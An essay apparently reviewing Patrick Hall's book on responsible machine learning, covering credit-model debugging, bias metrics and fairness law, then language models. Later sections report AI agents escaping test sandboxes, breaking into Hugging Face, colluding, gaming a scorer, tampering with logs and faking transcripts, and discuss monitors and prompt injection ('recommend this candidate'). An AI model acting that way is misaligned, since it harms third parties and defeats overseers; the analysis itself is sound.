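Chapter 8 has a section on fixing the "overemphasis of PAY_0", and Hall proposes several repairs in his notebooks. The most direct is to add better data, such as customers' debt-to-income ratios, which would show a lost job before the first late payment. As a stand-in, he added a measure of how much each customer's bills varied, and the AUC rose only from 0.7804 to 0.7825. He changed the depth of the trees at the same time, so the gain may not come from the new input.

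Another option is to blank out some PAY_0 values during training, which forces the model to use other inputs. Hall also proposes blanking them during scoring when a rule detects a likely error. That would be a bad idea for this model, because a blank makes a late payer look better than someone who paid in full. The lender would first have to retrain the model on data with blanks.

His safest proposal is to use a case worker or a simple set of published rules for customers who are more than two months late. This stops the lender from relying on the model where it has little evidence, though it doesn't improve the model.

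### The crash in Tempe

Chapter 3 ends with a fatal crash involving a system whose designers had made no provision for pedestrians outside a crossing. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. The designers had also delayed emergency action by one second to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off.

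A test with a pedestrian in the middle of the road probably would have revealed this, but measuring average accuracy on ordinary streets would not have. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, after the book came out, and received three years' probation.

### Measuring bias

Hall and colleagues write in chapter 4 that even a perfectly accurate model can cause harm through bias. They distinguish systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history, from statistical bias in data or models and from the human biases of the people who build them. NIST has complained that most efforts to address bias concentrate on computational factors, such as how representative a data set is.

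The usual test of outcomes is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's rate. If a lender approves 45% of group A and 60% of group B, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so group A would need an approval rate of at least 48% to avoid one. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978 and is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit for lenders.

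The ratio is less reliable for small groups. With 20 applicants in each group, the difference between approval rates of 45% and 60% could easily be luck, but with 2,000 in each it could not. The rule is also lenient where approval is common. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio is 0.91, which passes easily, although the first group is rejected ten times as often.

Chapter 4 sets this traditional approach beside a newer one, which tests whether the model works equally well for each group. The two can disagree. In the invented case, suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 60 of every 100 in group B. The model approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who wouldn't, in both groups:

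- Group A: 0.90 × 40 + 0.15 × 60 = 45 approvals
- Group B: 0.90 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 60 approvals

The model fails the four-fifths test even though the error rates are identical. A perfect model would have an even lower ratio, 40/60, or 0.67. When repayment rates differ, a lender can't equalise approvals without treating equally reliable applicants differently, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters. That includes deciding whether to trust the repayment rates, since past discrimination in jobs or credit may have produced them.

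The error rates in Hall's residual notebook imply that his credit model would approve about 70% of men and 76% of women, a ratio of 0.92. The model wrongly flagged 19.1% of the men who paid and 15.5% of the women who paid, which Hall considered fairly similar. He built in some of that gap when he used correlation to set the model's constraint on sex, which prevents it from ever rating a woman as riskier than an otherwise identical man.

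Removing sex from the inputs would end that, but it might leave proxy bias, in which other inputs carry the same information. Postcodes can stand in for race, for example. A tester can look for proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the credit inputs. If it succeeds, there should be a good business reason for keeping the inputs it relies on most.

### Four remedies and the law

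In chapter 10, *Testing and Remediating Bias with XGBoost*, the authors try four ways of reducing bias. They accept that none solves the problem, because fair scores don't guarantee fair outcomes, but argue that fair scores are still better than unfair ones.

Builders can change the training data, often by weighting the records. In the invented case, with equal numbers in the two groups, each group A applicant who repaid would count 1.25 times and each who defaulted 0.83 times. These weights are swapped for group B, so both groups repay half the time in the weighted data. Weighting corrects the data if the original records were biased but distorts it if they were accurate.

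They can instead change the training by adding a penalty for the gap between the groups' scores, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. They can also change the outputs, for instance by lowering the cutoff for group A. This works immediately, but two applicants with the same score can then get different answers because of their group.

The last option is to train many models and choose one that is nearly as accurate as the best and has a better adverse impact ratio. Underspecification helps because many models with similar AUCs treat groups differently. The chosen model's ratio will look better than it really is on the data used for the selection, so it needs to be tested on new data.

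The legal risks differ because US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, and separate cutoffs are the clearest example. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others, either without sufficient business need or when a less discriminatory rule would work as well. Choosing among models is the safest of the four remedies because the lender uses group membership only for testing and applies the same model to every applicant.

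Federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact since the book appeared. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The OCC removed disparate impact from its bank examinations that July. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed revising the Act's main regulation to say that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rules in January 2026.

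Lenders still have reasons to test. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and an agency can't overrule it, so mortgage lenders can face private lawsuits. States also have their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from the student lender Earnest. The state had alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college.

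The retreat makes some remedies riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results unless it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If that liability disappears from lending, lenders lose their best justification for adjusting decisions by group. However, *Ricci* concerned an exam that people had already taken, so a lender that compares models before using any of them is in a stronger position.

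### The bias bug bounty

A team can only measure bias against groups it has thought of. Chapter 4's case study shows how outsiders can help find other biases. In 2020, users complained that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces, and the company's own tests found a modest preference for white people and for women. In August 2021, Twitter released the code and offered prizes to outsiders who could find further harms. Hall was one of the judges. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and found that the model preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions. Other entrants reported bias against people with white hair and against Arabic script. An adverse impact ratio for race and sex would not have detected the biases involving age, weight or script.

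### Attacks on the model

Some outsiders look for weaknesses without waiting for a prize. Chapter 5, *Security for Machine Learning*, mentions Islamic State operatives who blurred their logos to get past social media filters. Chapter 11, *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, covers red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. A lender has five main kinds of attack to consider:

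| Attack | What it threatens | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | An outsider copies the model from its answers and can study the copy in private | Logins, query limits, less detailed answers |
| Adversarial examples | False inputs win a loan or spoil someone else's application | Checks on inputs, verified records |
| Membership inference | An outsider learns that a person's record was in the training data | Less memorisation, added noise |
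| Data poisoning | Altered training records tilt the model towards chosen people | Access controls, a log of changes |
| Backdoors | Hidden code gives a chosen answer to a secret input | Code review, comparison with a clean copy |

The authors train two XGBoost models for the chapter, an ordinary one and one with monotonicity constraints and strong L2 regularization, to test whether transparency and regularization are adequate defences. L2 regularization shrinks the score at the end of each tree branch, which equals

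−G / (H + λ)

where G and H are sums over the training records in that branch, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For 10 defaulters whose predicted risk is 20%, G is −8 and H is 1.6. Raising λ from 1 to 100 cuts the score from 3.08 to 0.08. For 1,000 such defaulters it falls only from 4.97 to 3.08. A handful of poisoned records therefore has much less influence, and the model memorises fewer individuals. The drawback is that a small group of honest customers loses influence in the same way, which may make the model less accurate for minorities.

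Constraints seem to offer less protection. They held in every test in Hall's sensitivity notebook, but the predictions for one customer still ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%. Hall warned that this consistency could even make a model easier to attack, since anyone can guess which way to change an input. His model had no extra regularization, so his results don't rule out that constraints and regularization work better together.

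For this credit model, ordinary security probably matters more than either. A lender takes PAY_0 from its own records, and a customer can improve it only by paying on time. Falsifying it would take an insider or a break-in. Hall therefore suggests checking whether employees, contractors or their associates are among the borrowers who defaulted after the model rated them as safe. Most of those borrowers will have had bad luck, so a match is a reason to check the access logs before accusing anyone.

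## Reception, and the advice since language models spread

The book has few independent reviews. In March 2026 it had ten ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.8 out of 5, too few to show much about its quality. The only written review there was from May 2023. The reviewer thought the content was good but the organisation was "all over the place", and wanted a few more rounds of editing.

The complaint about organisation is fair, though, because the book often explains a technique in one chapter and gives the code in another. Hall uses the book in his course at George Washington University, where he assigns each chapter of ideas together with the chapter that applies them to credit. He starts with explainable models, leaves governance until nearly the end and skips the two chapters on X-rays. Anyone reading alone could follow the same order.

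Chinese and Japanese editions of the book came out in 2025, two years after the original. O'Reilly Japan published the 476-page Japanese edition that September. Its blurb lists biometrics, infrastructure, education, employment, policing and border control among the uses covered, which is close to the European Union's list of high-risk uses.

### Hall's own view

In his 2024 interview with The AI Fundamentalists, Hall recalled finishing the book in April 2023, just as excitement over generative AI took hold. He had a "sinking feeling" that the book might no longer matter, and a year later he thought "the jury is still out". He hoped the book's attention to outcomes would last. He argued that users don't care how a system scores on a fixed test set, and that companies would do better to judge AI by its effects on "money and laws".

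He was much surer about high-stakes decisions, where he expected to spend five or ten years dealing with companies that used content generators when they "should have been using an explainable classifier from the book". He had little hope of talking them out of it, and warned listeners that pointing out a system's flaws at work might only put their jobs at risk.

In *Risk Management for LLMs*, a talk from late 2023, Hall described decisions made with large language models (LLMs) as "decision-making by guessing the next word". An LLM is trained on vast amounts of text, and it does produce its answers a word or part of a word at a time. But that doesn't show that its decisions are bad, and Hall would need evidence from actual decisions to support his position. A regression only multiplies and adds, and it can still predict defaults.

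### Extending the book to language models

Hall added a lecture on language models to his course, with standard tests for bias, toxic language and false answers. He also wrote a set of free templates with Daniel Atherton. *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (Hall and Atherton, 2024) ranks systems by likelihood and impact, much as the book does, and uses the ranking to set how much testing each system gets. Low-risk systems get only automated tests, medium-risk systems also get red-teaming, and high-risk systems get both, plus structured experiments and feedback from people. Hall and Atherton admit that they have no method for turning test results into an estimate of money lost, which is a serious gap because the book's materiality ranking depends on that figure.

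In July 2024 NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its risk framework that Hall wrote with seven others. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. One is confabulation, or stating falsehoods confidently, which the profile flags as a particular concern in consequential decisions. It also warns of "algorithmic monocultures". If many lenders or employers rent the same model, they make the same mistakes at once, and an applicant wrongly rejected by one may be rejected by the others too. The book's tests would miss this because they examine one firm's model at a time.

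GovAI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* argued that the draft asked for too much too soon, because some developers did not yet have the internal audit functions it recommended and some of its recommended actions relied on immature technology.

Hall then worked on ARIA, a NIST programme that tests AI applications with real people. In the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe, five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. A TV guide that must not reveal spoilers stood in for a system guarding private information, a meal planner for the risks of personalisation, and a travel planner for systems that state falsehoods with confidence. NIST tested each application with preset prompts, then with people trying to break it, then with people using it normally.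 The example scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier:

| Type of test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Normal use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST (2025) warns against comparing the columns, since the applications and tasks differ. Within each column, however, a different type of test found the most risk. A developer who had run only the preset prompts would have thought the travel planner almost flawless, and one who had run only the red-teaming would have underestimated the risk in the other two applications. These results support the focus on outcomes that Hall hoped would last, though the pilot is small and spoiling a TV plot is much less serious than refusing someone a mortgage.

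### Language models in lending and hiring

Several research teams have tested language models on the decisions Hall didn't want them to make. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri and colleagues gave language models no training examples and compared them with LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost, on real loan records. The language models identified sensible risk factors, but their written reasons for their predictions often disagreed with the Shapley values for the same predictions. Shapley values can also mislead, so the disagreement doesn't prove the written reasons wrong, but it does mean that a lender couldn't safely copy those reasons into a rejection letter.

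Hiring studies give stronger grounds for distrusting models' written reasons. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave several leading models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. An instruction to avoid discrimination worked when the prompts were simple. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of itself and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models' written reasoning contained no sign that race or sex had affected the decisions.

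An earlier mortgage experiment, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen and colleagues, 2024), found bias in the opposite direction. The researchers changed the stated race on otherwise identical applications. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval, and telling the model to be unbiased almost closed the gap. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the figures may be out of date. But the direction of the bias evidently depends on the model, the task and the wording, so a firm can't assume its own system is unbiased because someone else's test found no bias.

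The adverse impact ratio still works when the decisions come from a chatbot rather than a regression, because it is calculated from the decisions alone. The résumé experiments add a more direct test, changing only the name, which applies the book's sensitivity analysis to text. This test also matters legally, because an answer that changes with the name looks like disparate treatment, which the federal retreat from disparate impact does not affect.

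The remedies carry over less well. A firm that rents a model usually can't reweight its training data or add a fairness penalty, but it can compare several models and prompts and choose the least biased combination that does the job. If it has access to the model's internal numbers, it can also find the patterns that correspond to race and sex and remove them while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks did this and cut the gaps to below 2.5%.

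Tests by race or sex would also miss some biases. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models favor résumés they generated. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

Hall's rule therefore holds up for lending, though there are better reasons for it than that language models guess the next word. A lender can't impose a monotonicity constraint on a rented language model, so it can't guarantee that paying late never helps an applicant. It can still use the language model to extract figures from payslips and bank statements, and pass them to an EBM or a constrained XGBoost model that makes the decision. The case for the rule is weaker in hiring, because much of the evidence is text that the book's classifiers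 can't process.

### Debugging and red-teaming

Hall suggested using the usual methods to test the final answer when a language model is one step in a process that ends in a yes or no. Residual analysis still works there, because the outcome eventually becomes known, such as whether a borrower repaid.

A chatbot's free-form responses are harder to check because there may be no agreed right answer. Debugging a chatbot requires human judges, whose judgments need to be compared with one another. In the ARIA pilot, annotators judging whether an application had broken its rules answered "unable to determine" 111 times, "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times.

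Hall also criticised trying to trick the model by hand, because one person can't make enough attempts to find rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who tries 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure, and needs roughly 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance. He proposed using one language model to generate many random prompts for another, much as he had run a million random rows through his credit model. He also wanted testers to unplug servers, turn off the air conditioning and type in invented languages.

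The meaning of "red-teaming" has since broadened. In Fiddler's *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, Hall observed that people working on generative AI often use the word for any validation, and he didn't mind as long as the testing was thorough, adversarial and objective. But this loose usage can hide which tests a team has left out. Model extraction, data poisoning and the other attacks in chapter 11 still apply to language models, but the chapter's XGBoost examples have no equivalent of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. For example, a job applicant could put "recommend this candidate" in white text on a white page. This attack doesn't work on a credit model that takes only numbers from the lender's own records.

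### The July 2026 break-in

The credit examples don't prepare readers for the danger from agents, which can run programs and use websites by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let in outside investigators, who published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

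Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days working out how to make a scorer accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) reports that the scorer they feared would read their transcripts didn't exist. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents that coordinated at roughly 700.

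Much of the governance the book recommends would have helped. OpenAI had a system that monitors what models write as they reason, but it wasn't running on these agents. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that the system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible given how much the agents wrote down. The book advises firms to monitor a model from its release, but OpenAI never intended to release this research model. For agents, the inventory, the monitoring and the power to shut a system down have to be in place before the first test.

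Hall noticed in 2023 that the person with the authority to switch a system off may be on a different continent from the person who knows how. A rehearsal of the shutdown plan would reveal this weakness, which matters far more with agents that can do damage overnight.

The book's advice on forecasting incidents held up less well. Its quickest method is to look up past failures of similar systems, and no earlier case resembled hundreds of agents conspiring to fool a scorer. NIST's profile had the same gap because NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. A designer who searches for precedents today will find this case, but the method will still miss new kinds of failure.

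The investigation also shows how hard effective challenge becomes. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 7 to 13 July, and they could not query the main model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and roughly 7% of those they evaluated contained passages the agents had faked. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to get through the material, although one of these had played a minor part in the incident, and they found one of the summaries substantially misleading. METR put the cost of the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, at about $400,000. The book recommends an incident plan as a cheap control for small firms. The plan is still cheap to write, but investigating an incident like this one is expensive.

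The Decoder reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. That is close to how transport accidents are investigated, which the book holds up as a model. OpenAI's limits on access prevented that kind of investigation here.

Explaining what an agent did is even harder. Shapley values are of little use for explaining a week of actions by hundreds of agents. Investigators mostly read the agents' written reasoning instead, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

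Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to seek a complete account of how neural networks work. It now prioritizes safety work that can produce useful results within about 18 months, including monitors that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of the new methods translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that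 it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, a description could be plausible but wrong, as a list of Shapley values can. The researchers checked their findings by other methods, and anyone using the tool should do the same.

The UK's AI Security Institute urges similar caution in its *Technical primer* (2026), which describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. For agents, then, nothing yet replaces the book's explainable model. Even without understanding an agent's reasons, a firm can restrict the agent's actions and require a person to approve any that can't be undone.

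### Hall's forecasts

In 2024 Hall told The AI Fundamentalists that generative AI was "too big to fail". He thought it wouldn't really work or make money, but that investors had put in too much to let it fail. He described AI systems as technologies that memorise and calculate but cannot reason or judge.

The part about reasoning has not held up well. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. But Hall was partly talking about the systems of 2024 and the promise that they would soon serve as doctors and lawyers. One of his examples was McDonald's, which did end its trial of AI order-taking at drive-throughs that year.

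He was partly right about money. CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion. Customers are clearly willing to pay, but it is still uncertain whether the business can cover its costs.

Hall also thought that a company adopting generative AI should worry most about copyright, and much less about weapons advice or "impossible hacks". Copyright did prove expensive for one developer, Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But Hall was advising adopters, and large vendors such as Microsoft had already promised to protect them against many copyright claims.

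Hall greatly underestimated the likelihood of harm from hacking by AI agents. In his 2023 talk he had gone further and called it a waste of money to manage the risk of models acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Less than three years later, agents were using stolen credentials to get into another company's systems, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure test environments. A firm that gives agents access to its network should now rank a break-in near the top of its list of risks, but Hall's order may still be right for a firm that only uses a chatbot to draft advertisements.
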